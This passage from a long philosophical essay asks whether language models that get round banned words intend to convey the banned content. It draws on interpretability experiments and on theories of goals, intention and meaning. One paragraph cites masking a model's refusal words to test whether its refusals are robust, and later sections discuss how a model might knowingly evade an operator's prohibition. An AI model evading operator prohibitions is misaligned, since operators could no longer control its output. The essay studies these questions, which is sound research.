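The average is across positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and scoring the result against the vocabulary gives the tokens that the state makes the model more likely, on average, to produce at some point. Each token has its own direction in each layer. Researchers can measure how strongly a state points in that direction, and they can swap two tokens' directions without changing the rest of the state.

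One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the prompt doesn't contain that word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such replacements made the expected new answer the model's top answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

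Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had computed the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

If the state really is shared, the same exchange should change the answers to other questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model while it completed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match China. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 such exchanges succeeded, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its states for them may not line up with the directions the lens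 finds. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that these results apply to bans on "two" or "six".

Another example comes closer to showing one meaning expressed in different words. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answers with the Chinese for "big", and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" before it answers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced these with "long" and "longer", the answer changed to the Chinese for "long", so a state that the lens labels in English was helping to select a Chinese word.

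So the model's content isn't tied to the particular word it writes, though it may still be tied to words in general. The lens can find only directions that belong to tokens, which would make any such tie look stronger than it is, so Gurnee and colleagues built a second measure of each unspoken concept by averaging the model's states over prompts that hinted at it in different ways. They then split this measure into a part made of token directions and a remainder. The token part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they held the token part fixed, that 28% fell to 6%.

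Premise 2 says that the model represents content "apart from its wording". These experiments support the premise if that means apart from any one wording. They count somewhat against it if it means apart from words altogether, because the part of a state associated with words has most of the effect in these tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this could be because a language model can act only by producing tokens. A workaround needs only the first reading to be true, since the banned word is just one way to word the content.

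The experiments also suggest that a model can write fluently without relying much on these states. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Most next-token predictions in ordinary text stayed the same, but accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell sharply. The model tended to continue with something generic that fitted the sentence, much as some bans produced a fluent line on another subject. Fluent text after a ban is therefore poor evidence that the model still represents the banned content.

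### A seahorse with no emoji

The token for an idea can be missing even when no operator has banned it. For example, many chatbots insist that there is a seahorse emoji, but there has never been one, and a formal proposal to add it failed in 2018. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes the programmer Theia Vogel, who investigated the error and suggests that models may have learned it from the many people who make it, or may have generalised from the other sea creatures that have emoji.

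When a user asks for the emoji, the model often produces the wrong one, detects the mismatch in its own text, and tries again. Vogel studied this loop with the logit lens. The logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens, scores a middle layer's state as if it were the final layer's.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces an explanation it credits to Brian Huang. To produce output, the model has to build a final state that resembles the vector for the right token or tokens. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches that combination, so the model outputs the one whose vector is closest, perhaps a fish or a horse.

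If this is right, the model has an internal state for something it has no token to express, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that internal states are just lists of likely next tokens. The state is also wrong about the world, and many philosophers treat the possibility of being wrong as a mark of representing something. But the state combines two familiar parts, "seahorse" and "emoji", that each have a word, and the model can easily write "seahorse emoji" in English.

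The case also shows that content inside a model can fail to reach the reader. The model seems to represent a seahorse, but the nearest available token is a fish, and someone who sees only the fish won't recover the seahorse. People usually infer the reverse from workarounds. An experimenter who judged the model by the fish alone would underestimate it. The case is also compatible with redistribution, since the model outputs the closest token for the same reason that it outputs a synonym after a ban.

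### Rhymes chosen before the line

A shared state could form at the last moment. The best-known evidence that models prepare words in advance comes from rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose first line ends with "grab it" and second with "rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's computation using features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a concept. According to *how a llm thinks*, a summary of the work, they drew each feature as a point in a graph, removed those with little influence on the output, and grouped related ones by hand. At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended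 in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended in "green".

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar with the Jacobian lens. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned ending had also affected the word before it.

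These results are good evidence that something exists in advance, but they don't show that it is the content. Suppressing "rabbit" removed the animal from the poem, and the replacement, "habit", preserved only the word's sound. A workaround instead keeps the content and changes the form. If the model had written about a "hare" or a "bunny", the experiment would have supported premise 2 directly, although the couplet would no longer have rhymed.

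The intervention also differs from a token ban. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the concept before the line began, so the model had the whole line to build toward another ending. A ban on the token " rabbit" would leave the plan in place, and the model would probably write most of a line meant to end in "rabbit" before the ban blocked the last word. Planning may therefore worsen the dead ends described earlier.

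It remains unclear how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku qualitative and applies simpler methods to many models. The researchers could change a poem's rhyme, or an answer such as "whale" to a question, by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal states. They also point to experiments in which a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer and the model writes reasoning that justifies it. The answer must have influenced the model before it wrote the reasoning. This is closer than a planned rhyme to having content in advance of the words, although the nudge came from the prompt.

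In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui report a largely negative result from testing Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes on rhyming couplets. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break, and this became easier in larger models. But when they replaced internal states to test whether the models relied on that information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B did.

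The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Steering shows that a model can respond to an added vector, but not whether it relies on its own states in the same way when nobody interferes. Replacing its states with ones from another run is a better test of that. A model that doesn't plan a rhyme at the line break could still produce one by using the first line when it generates the last word.

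### What probing and steering can establish

Ma and Rui's readings illustrate the main weakness of probing, which means training a simple program to predict some fact from a model's internal state. The first line of a couplet already determines the rhyme. If that line ends in "night", a probe can correctly predict "-ight" from a state that only records the word the model has just read. A probe can therefore predict a coming rhyme even if the model hasn't planned one.

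An internal state can even have the right label without being used for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it answered different questions about them.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
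| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, when one sentence is in French | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks. The exchange changed the answer almost every time in the first two tasks and hardly ever in the other two. The model must have some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but that information evidently doesn't come from the state the lens labels "Spanish".

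Anyone who wants to explain workarounds by pointing to a readable state faces a serious problem, because the model may not use that state to produce a synonym. Naming an author depends on the labelled state but continuing a passage doesn't, and producing a synonym could resemble either task. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will use these states. Only an intervention during an actual workaround could show whether the model is using one.

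A large enough steering push can force a model into states it would never reach by itself, and its output may then reflect the push more than the model. Random pushes of the same size are a useful control, as is a specific prediction, like the change from 8 legs to 6, that a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce. If more than half of the exchanges in the test with countries, months, animals and numbers failed at normal strength, either the method misses part of the state or the model often uses something else.

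A more philosophical objection is that a state could pass all these tests without being a meaning. It could be a junction where learned associations cross, with "France" leading to "Paris" in one context and "Europe" in another. A defender of premise 2 can accept most of this. On the strict association account, no single state stands for the content across contexts, but a junction that many different computations use does stand for it. These experiments don't address whether the state also has meaning in a fuller sense, with a connection to the actual country, and premise 2 doesn't depend on that.

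In these studies, a "plan" is an internal state that forms early and affects later words. Whether such a state amounts to an intention is a philosophical question about what an intention is.

### Recording a model during a ban

None of these studies recorded a model's internal states during a token ban, though other researchers may have done so. Candussio and colleagues used internal features in their Taboo experiment to impose a ban rather than to observe one.

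Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing a ban given as an instruction when they asked models to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The models copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept appeared among the lens's top five words in nearly every trial. This fits Paech and colleagues' warning about pink elephants. In the model with further training, the lens also showed "damn" in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but they note that the instruction could have produced the word. In a separate example, they found that a model needed a concept's direction in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it. Obeying an instructed ban therefore seems to require some representation of what it forbids.

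Testing a silent ban would require a different experiment. Researchers could run one on an open model, using the code that Gurnee and colleagues have released for the Jacobian lens.

1. Let the model write freely, and stop whenever its next word would be " spider". Choose texts in which no prompt has asked for a spider.
2. Continue many times from that point with every form of the word banned, recording the internal states at each token.
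3. Ask readers who see only the finished text whether it conveys a spider, and sort the continuations into workarounds and failures.
4. Compare how strongly the model represents a spider in the two groups.
5. Repeat the continuations, exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside the model after the first substitute token, and check whether "the eight-legged thing in its web" becomes something with six legs and a nest.

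The fourth step needs a measure that doesn't depend on the word. The lens's direction for "spider" reflects a disposition to write that token, so if it stayed active after the ban, the model might only be about to attempt the banned word again. Averaging the model's states over texts that imply a spider without naming one, as Gurnee and colleagues did for other concepts, would reduce this problem. The fifth step needs random changes of the same size for comparison.

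The model's state at the banned position is the same with or without the ban, so recording it there would show nothing about the ban's effect. Researchers would need to test how later positions use that state. Attention heads give later positions access to what the model computed at earlier ones, so the state that was about to produce " spider" remains available after the substitute has begun. Researchers could block access to that one position and count how many workarounds remain. A sharp drop would suggest that the model had been using content that was already present when the ban took effect. If the number hardly changed, the model could be inferring the spider again from the surrounding text, or continuing from the substitute's first word.

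## Fixed ends, varied means and the concept of intention

According to premise 3, reaching the same end by different means is evidence of intention. The best-known version of this idea comes from the psychologist William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; preface dated 1890). Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never move round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her.

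The filings have a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents. With Romeo "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can vary indefinitely. James also contrasts air bubbles, which rise through water and get stuck under an upturned jar, with a frog, which swims back down and searches until it finds the rim. His explanation is that an intelligent agent has an idea of the end before reaching it, and this idea helps determine what the agent does. He takes the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind.

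A workaround looks like Romeo's behaviour, with the ban as the wall. But another frog in the same chapter shows how little it may take to meet this standard. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then cuts off that foot, the left foot will often do the job instead. Pflüger and Lewes, two earlier writers on the nervous system, concluded that the right leg had originally moved for a purpose, because a mere trigger mechanism would only have swung the stump through the air. (Sometimes that is all that happens.)

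James reported their argument without endorsing it. In his next chapter, he described the frog's spinal cord as an arrangement of cells that turns skin irritation into defensive movements, almost as regularly as a jumping-jack. A token ban resembles the amputation because it removes the usual means and leaves the rest of the system intact. If a headless frog can find a second means, then a language model's finding one can't be strong evidence that the model intends anything.

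### Persistence and plasticity

Twentieth-century philosophers tried to describe this pattern without mentioning minds. R. B. Braithwaite proposed plasticity as a sign of goal-directedness in 1953, and Ernest Nagel later used both plasticity and persistence. Bedau gives Nagel's definitions in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to an end state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state.

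Mammals keep the water content of their blood at about 90% in this way. After a drink, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster and the muscles release less into it. After heavy sweating, the kidneys remove water more slowly and the muscles release more.

A marble in a bowl also fits both definitions. It reaches the bottom from any side, and it returns if someone pushes it away. The effect of a token ban can look very much like the marble's behavior. If clay covers the bottom of the bowl, the marble settles at the lowest point left. Similarly, software that always picks the highest-scoring token will pick the next one when the most probable token is masked.

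Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the variables that govern the system to be independent of each other. Bedau describes several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

- Suppose the system needs two independent variables. A pendulum that hangs from a rubber band has them, because gravity affects it and so does the temperature, which changes the band's length.
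- Suppose it needs two independent forces that restore the end state. A steel pendulum above a magnet has those.
- Suppose the two forces must also be coordinated. That excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the blood system too, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the water in the blood.
- Suppose the system's own structure must produce the balance, as in a steam engine with a governor that controls its speed. The bowl's structure does this for the marble. Smash the bowl, and the marble no longer returns to the same place.

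Bedau argues that a system doesn't have a goal just because its end state matters to somebody. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. Similarly, an operator's annoyance that a banned word's content keeps coming back doesn't make its return a goal of the model. Bedau thinks definitions of goals repeatedly fail because they try to leave out value. If he is right, counting workarounds can't by itself show that the content's return is a goal.

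Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, also concludes that behaviour alone can't identify a goal. A salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, so a goal can guide behaviour even when it is never reached. People also often change their goals or give up. The alternative he finds most promising is that the system has an inner state representing the goal. The system could, for example, compare this state with its actual situation and then change the situation.

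His example of the *Portia* spider shows why it helps to examine the mechanism behind a behaviour. This spider detours round obstacles to reach its prey, even when it loses sight of the prey on the way, and it appears to scan the ground first as if planning a route. Experiments suggest that it follows a simple rule based on whether it sees horizontal lines. An observer who saw only the detours would probably credit it with a plan. Premise 3 therefore depends on premise 2 more than it appears to in the argument, because we can't tell a goal from a regular result without some idea of what produces the result.

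None of this refutes premise 3, which claims only that the pattern is evidence. Its strength as evidence depends on a ratio. If *I* stands for an intention and *W* for a workaround, then

$$\frac{P(I \mid W)}{P(\text{not } I \mid W)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(W \mid I)}{P(W \mid \text{not } I)}$$

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a model has the relevant intention, and expects a workaround 80% of the time if it does and 70% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing a workaround should raise that 10% to only about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the redistribution explanation gives a reason to think that workarounds are about as likely without the intention as with it, at least for simple synonyms. Behaviour that appeared 60% of the time with the intention and 6% without it would raise the same 10% to about 53%. So a defender of the premise needs behaviour that would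 be unlikely from redistribution alone.

### Intentions as commitments

Philosophers of action have more demanding accounts of intention, which suggest what that behaviour might be. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that an intention is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. People decide in advance what they are going to do, and those decisions guide what they do later. Someone can want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both. But intending to do both would be irrational, because a person's intentions have to fit together into a plan that could succeed if her beliefs are true.

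Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's essays, lists further requirements. A person needs a special reason to abandon a plan she has adopted. Plans also start out sketchy, and she has to fill them in with workable smaller plans when the time comes. If she intends to be in Leeds tonight, she has to work out how to get there, for instance by finding a train, and she should rule out conflicting options, such as dinner in London.

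In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque express commitment in formal logic by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Their main building block is the persistent goal, which *Cohen and Levesque - intention*, a 1994 online summary, defines with two conditions.

1. The agent has the goal that something will eventually be true, and believes that it isn't true yet.
2. The agent will not drop the goal before it either believes that the thing has come true or believes that it never will.

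An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done that action right after believing it was about to do it. The belief condition presumably excludes doing the action by accident. The summary also lists seven properties that Cohen and Levesque, following Bratman, expect of any reasonable theory of intention. For example, agents keep track of whether they are succeeding and tend to try again if they fail, and they need not intend all the side effects they expect.

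That last property matters for workarounds because the banned word's content could return as a side effect of pursuing another end. Suppose a model is solving an arithmetic problem, the software masks "total", and the model writes "sum". If the model has an end here, it is more likely to be solving the problem than expressing the idea of a total.

Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He hits the first target through skill, and so he hits it intentionally. But he was trying just as hard to hit the second, so if he had intended to hit the first, he would have intended to hit both, which would be irrational when he knew he couldn't. On his view, a person who does something intentionally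 must intend something, but not necessarily the thing they do. So even a model that conveyed a banned word's content intentionally might not have intended to convey it.

The planned rhymes from the last section are closer to Bratman's idea of intention than a single substituted word is. When a model settles on "rabbit" at the start of a line, that choice guides the rest of the line, and the model still has to fill in the words between. But the experiments removed the plan rather than obstructing it, so they didn't test whether the model was committed to it. A test of commitment would leave the plan alone, force an awkward word into the middle of the line, and check whether the line still ended in "rabbit".

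### Four tests and three cases

These accounts suggest four tests for whether a system is pursuing an end.

1. An observer can specify the end without looking at the behaviour that supposedly serves it.
2. The system uses certain means because they reach the end, and would use others if those stopped working.
3. When an attempt fails, the system registers the failure and tries again.
4. Its effort stops when it succeeds.

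In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama similarly require genuine teleological behaviour to begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or change strategy, and end in a meaningful way. They count coherently abandoning the goal as one such ending, which is sensible because people also stop when they realise they can't succeed.

The marble fails most of these tests. It will stop in a dent halfway down the bowl as readily as at the bottom, and stay there. But a heating system with a thermostat and a backup boiler arguably passes all four, even though it has no plans to keep consistent. Passing the tests is therefore evidence that a system is pursuing an end, but having an intention in Bratman's sense requires more.

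Research on animals offers a way to check whether a system chooses means because they work. Okasha describes two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. For the first, experimenters teach a rat to press a lever for food, then condition it so that the food loses its appeal. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is only a habit. The second requires that the rat be able to learn that the food now depends on a different action, if that changes. Okasha considers the second too strict for animals in general, but both could be adapted to language models.

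For instance, an experimenter could state in the prompt that "pair" means a set of three, and then silently ban "two". A model that had been using "a pair" because it conveys the number should switch to something like "one on each side", but a model that had been using it because "two" and "pair" appear in similar contexts would probably keep using it. To match the test with the unappealing food, the experimenter could change the task so that the number no longer matters, and see whether the workaround disappears.

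Shapley's experiments with "two" banned show how the four tests apply to short answers. The end is easy to specify in advance, because the question about hands has a correct answer. GPT-4's "twp" conveys that answer to a reader who recognises the typo. But it is a poor choice of means, because "a pair" would have been clearer and GPT-4 added nothing to explain the odd word. We can infer little from GPT-4 stopping there, since an answer to this question would normally end after the number.

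The masked arithmetic problems in *Decoding-Level Taboo* are better evidence. An answer key fixes the end independently, and the Gemma instruct model usually still reached the correct answer. But at each masked position the software substituted the second-ranked word, so the model could choose its means only in how it continued from those words. The software also masked almost every word, whether or not it mattered to the solution, so most of the substitutions may have needed no repair.

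GPT-3.5's "four hands" fails the tests unless we redefine the end to suit the behaviour. Someone could claim that the end all along was to put a number word where one belongs, which "four hands" does. Okasha discusses a similar problem using an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, but the benefit comes from something that usually goes with the light. Wright thought this was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. Wright suggests using artificial light to find out what the plankton are tracking.

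In ordinary text, correctness and fluency usually go together. When "two" was banned, GPT-3.5's answer was still fluent but no longer gave the correct number. If the model was pursuing any end in that answer, the evidence suggests it was aiming for an acceptable sentence more than a true one.

Cohen and Levesque's definition also allows for an agent that stops too early because it wrongly believes it has succeeded. Shapley, or anyone repeating his test, could easily check for this by lifting the ban and asking the model whether its last answer was right. An immediate no would mean that the model had the knowledge to notice the failure but didn't use it while writing.

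### Whether a model registers a forced word

The test that requires another attempt after a failure is probably the most useful of the four, because redistributed probability doesn't by itself predict that a model will repair its text. It is also the hardest to apply to a silent ban, because the model can detect a failure only from an unexpected word in its own output.

A phrase ban leaves even less, because the sampler deletes the failed attempt. The whole process fits the description of trying again after failure and stopping on success, but the sampler checks the text and retries, not the model.

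James reports an argument from the German philosopher Liebmann that illustrates what registering a failure involves. A slow clock follows the same mechanical laws as an accurate one and doesn't notice that it is slow. A man who means to say that he must go to the wharf to buy coal may instead say "I must go to the coal to buy the wharf", but he knows at once that he has made a mistake, which requires comparing his words with what he meant. A language model could compare a forced word with the prompt, with facts it learned in training, or with its own earlier internal states, which later positions can still access.

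Recovery differs from correction. In recovery, the later words bring the text back to the right content without any sign that something went wrong. If a ban forces a model to write "Humans have four", it could recover by continuing with "limbs, two of which end in hands" or, if "two" is still banned, "limbs, and the upper ones end in hands". In correction, the model marks the word as a mistake and replaces it, as in "Humans have four, or rather a pair". Recovery is weaker evidence of intention, because a model that simply continues any text plausibly will often return to familiar content. Correction seems to require comparing what the text says with what it should have said.

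*Decoding-Level Taboo* provides evidence of recovery and suggests that further training teaches models to rebuild a valid line of reasoning after the mask removes their preferred words. The results for the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo instruct models fit this explanation, but a correct final answer doesn't show where, or whether, the model repaired its reasoning.

The smaller Llama instruct model mostly failed to recover and wrote the same divisions again and again. These repetition loops look much more like James's filings pressed against the card than like his frog, which tries somewhere else when it meets the glass of the jar.

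But this experiment is badly suited to finding corrections. Explicit corrections usually begin with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually". If such a word is the model's most likely next word, the mask will generally block it, so the test tends to suppress corrections exactly when the model is most likely to make one. A fairer test would force a single word and then let the model continue without the mask.

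The seahorse emoji is a clearer example of correction, although no operator has banned anything. Each wrong animal leads to another attempt at the same target. These attempts also fit well with Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. A model that treats the emoji as real has no reason to believe either.

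One reservation is that the user asked for the emoji, so the end came from the prompt. Another is that the model may have learned the pattern from people who correct themselves in writing, since "no, that's not it" often follows a wrong answer in the training text. But people also learn how to correct themselves, so having learned the pattern doesn't make it meaningless. The important question is whether the correction depends on the emoji being wrong. If a model asked for a fish emoji also rejected a correct fish, its rejections would have little to do with whether the emoji was wrong.

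The same control would work for forced words. An experimenter could ask how many hands humans have and how many legs dogs have, force the word "four" into both answers ("Humans have four" and "Dogs have four"), and then remove all restrictions. If the model registers failures, it should retract or repair the answer about humans and leave the one about dogs alone. The experimenter could also force a misspelling such as "twp" for "two", which readers can still understand. A model that corrected "twp" but not the claim that humans have four hands would be preserving its spelling more than its meaning.

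Internal measurements could provide evidence where the output doesn't. The "damn" that Gurnee and colleagues found in a model's internal states may have been a sign that it had registered a failure. If a similar signal appeared after a forced error, and removing it reduced the number of repairs, that would link the failure to the next attempt. Their model had received an instruction, however, so the result may not hold for silent bans.

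### Whether a workaround resists the operator

People readily describe workarounds as a contest between the model and its operator. The forum participant, for example, thought that the AI had figured out how to start the response it wanted. Okasha cites psychological research suggesting that people have a built-in tendency, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none. Even if a model does have ends, it could relate to the person who imposed the ban in three quite different ways when banned content returns.

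The simplest is survival, in which content returns under a ban that the model's input doesn't mention. A driver whose navigation software leaves out a closed road isn't defying the council that closed it, and she may never learn of the closure. Her route may frustrate the council if it wanted to keep traffic out of the whole area, but that depends on the council's aims, not hers.

Sometimes an operator would want the content to survive. *Decoding-Level Taboo* proposes masking the words that a model usually uses to refuse harmful requests. If the model then complies, its refusals were shallow, and if it finds another way to refuse, they were robust. A refusal in new words would be a workaround in the same sense as "saucepan", but nobody would call it resistance, because the operator wanted the refusal. So content surviving a ban doesn't by itself show that the model opposed the operator.

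When a model is told not to use a word, rewording is often a form of compliance. An operator who tells a model not to write "delve" presumably wants it to write something else. Whether the new wording complies depends on whether the operator prohibited the word or what it refers to. The AI Dungeon players who banned "car" to keep cars out of their stories would have objected to "automobile", but an editor who was tired of the word "car" might have welcomed it.

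Prompt-level bans also make failures hard to interpret because, as *Decoding-Level Taboo* points out, a model may fail either by not following the rule or by being unable to reason in other words. The paper includes a small check that combines the two kinds of ban, in which models were told to avoid a certain word while the software also masked their preferred words. Some answers that had complied now broke the rule and others did the reverse, but overall compliance did not fall in any of the four model families. The check used only 25 prompts, so the result only suggests that silently masking a model's preferred words doesn't make it use forbidden ones more often.

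A workaround would be defiance only if the model knowingly evaded the prohibition. The model would have to represent the prohibition, represent its own output as conveying what the prohibition was meant to keep out, and produce that output at least partly because it conveys this. Suppose an operator asks for a summary of a novel and says not to reveal that the uncle dies, and the model writes that the family gathers for his funeral. This reveals the death, but the model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the word "dies", or may not have connected the funeral with the instruction.

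An experimenter could begin to separate these possibilities in three steps.

1. Give the same task with two prohibitions, one against the word "dies" and one against revealing the death. A model that complies by rewording should mention the funeral only under the first.
2. If it mentions the funeral under both, ask in a separate conversation whether a sentence about a man's funeral reveals that he has died. If the model says yes, it has the knowledge needed to recognise the breach.
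3. Check whether the breach depends on the prohibition. A careless model should mention the funeral about as often as it would with no instruction, whereas one that is getting round the rule should replace open statements of the death with indirect ones.

Even the last result could have an explanation other than evasion, because a model that only partly follows an instruction may also use indirect wording. Finding a representation of the forbidden concept inside the model would be compatible with both obedience and evasion, since Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs some such representation to obey the ban. Researchers would need to find a representation of the ban itself and show that changing it changes the indirect wording.

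Under a silent ban, a model would first have to discover that there was a ban. This isn't impossible in principle, because the model's earlier states contain information about which tokens it favoured. If it gave one token a probability of $p$ at each of $n$ positions and the token never appeared, the chance of this happening without interference is

$$(1-p)^n$$

In the recipe, " pot" had a probability of 84%, so ordinary random sampling would choose something else 16% of the time. A single absence is therefore weak evidence of interference, but " pot" would be absent from five such positions by chance only about once in 9,500 attempts. A model that kept track of these absences could infer that something was interfering with its output, although the calculation doesn't show that any model does so.

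To test whether a model can detect a ban, an experimenter could silently block a common word, let the model write several paragraphs that would normally contain it, and then ask which word it had been unable to use. The question would have to offer lettered options because the model can't name a word that the software blocks. The experimenter should also ask the question after runs with no ban, and ask a fresh copy of the model after showing it the altered paragraphs. The fresh copy could notice that a common word is missing but would not have the original run's internal states, so only a higher score from the original model would suggest that it had detected the interference itself.

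## From intention to communicative intention

Premise 4 is that the intention behind a workaround is communicative, and a communicative intention requires an audience. A language model could pass every test for having a goal without addressing anyone. It would keep to one result, repair a sentence that a forced word had spoiled, and stop once the text was right. Someone solving a crossword does the same when she rubs out an answer that doesn't fit, tries another and stops when the grid is full, but she isn't telling anyone anything. A model could likewise write "saucepan" when the operator blocks "pot" because it aims to produce a complete recipe in which something holds the water, without intending to tell a cook anything.

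### Grice's three clauses

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) gives the standard account of communicative intention. It begins by separating two senses of "mean". In the first sense, spots mean measles, and if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean it. In the second, three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor has made a mistake. Only the second sense requires somebody who means something by the sign. An engineer who sees "saucepan" in an output and concludes that the model had given some probability to cooking vessels is treating the word as meaningful in the first sense, as a doctor treats spots.

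Grice reaches his definition of the second sense by testing weaker ones. He first considers whether a person means something by an act if she intends it to make someone believe something. But a murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to form a belief, and he hasn't told the detective anything. So Grice adds that the audience must recognise the intention. Herod still meets this definition when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist. He wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this, but the head would convince her whatever he wanted.

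Grice shows what is missing by comparing two imagined cases. In one, he shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y being too familiar with Mrs. X. In the other, he draws the scene for Mr. X instead. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he found it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling. Grice says that he means something by the drawing but not by the photograph.

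His 1969 paper *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* sets this out in three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if, for some audience, she produces it intending that

1. the audience respond in a particular way, for instance by forming a belief,
2. the audience recognise that she intends this response, and
3. the audience respond that way on the basis of recognising it.

A friend whose phone won't send the word "pot" might text the cook to use "the thing you do pasta in". She wants him to believe that he needs the pot, which satisfies the first clause, and to see what she means, which satisfies the second. She satisfies the third by relying on him to see it, since he could otherwise think she meant the colander. A model might produce the same phrase under a token ban, but the phrase alone doesn't show that any of the three clauses is satisfied.

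The 1969 paper also covers two cases that matter for chatbots. A student who writes "1815" in an exam isn't trying to teach the examiner the date of Waterloo, so Grice changes the intended response to the examiner thinking that the student believes it. Most people who test a ban by asking how many hands humans have already know the answer, as the examiner does. Grice also widens the account to include notes and diaries written for no particular reader, provided that some suitable kind of reader could work out what the writer meant. A model therefore wouldn't need to know who its user is to mean something.

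Grice also doesn't require conscious planning. When a speaker hasn't announced a plan, we assume that she intends what people normally convey by those words, and we use the context to settle doubts. If a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, we assume he wants a fire pump, not a bicycle pump. But we make this assumption about someone we already accept as a speaker, so using it to show that a model has communicative intentions would take premise 4 for granted.

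### An argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. If they are right, a model's output has no content of its own, so a workaround doesn't preserve the banned word's content. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it.

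Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions fix meaning. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge her statement false. If the most sensible reading of her words settled what she had said, her statement would be true, so they conclude that her intention must settle it. They extend the point to all words, since any string could belong to endlessly many possible languages.

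A speaker's intentions can be implicit. Sita intends to say that there is an animal in the window if her thought that there is one explains why she speaks as she does. Whether a model has such intentions therefore depends on the mechanism that produces its words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that nothing inside a model explains its words in this way, including that tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning and that training teaches a model only which tokens tend to follow which.

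They also contrast speakers with language models in a way that bears directly on workarounds. Someone who knows the way from Jackson Heights to New York University can word her directions in many ways and still express the same proposition. But the tokens that a model samples from have no proposition in common, and the model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

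This compares whole sentences with single tokens, which biases the comparison against the model. The first syllables of Sita's possible replies don't share a proposition either. A fairer comparison would use complete answers. If an operator bans "Roosevelt Avenue" and the model still directs people to that station in nearly every run by describing where it is, then its possible answers have something in common, at least for a reader. So a high rate of workarounds would count against this part of the argument.

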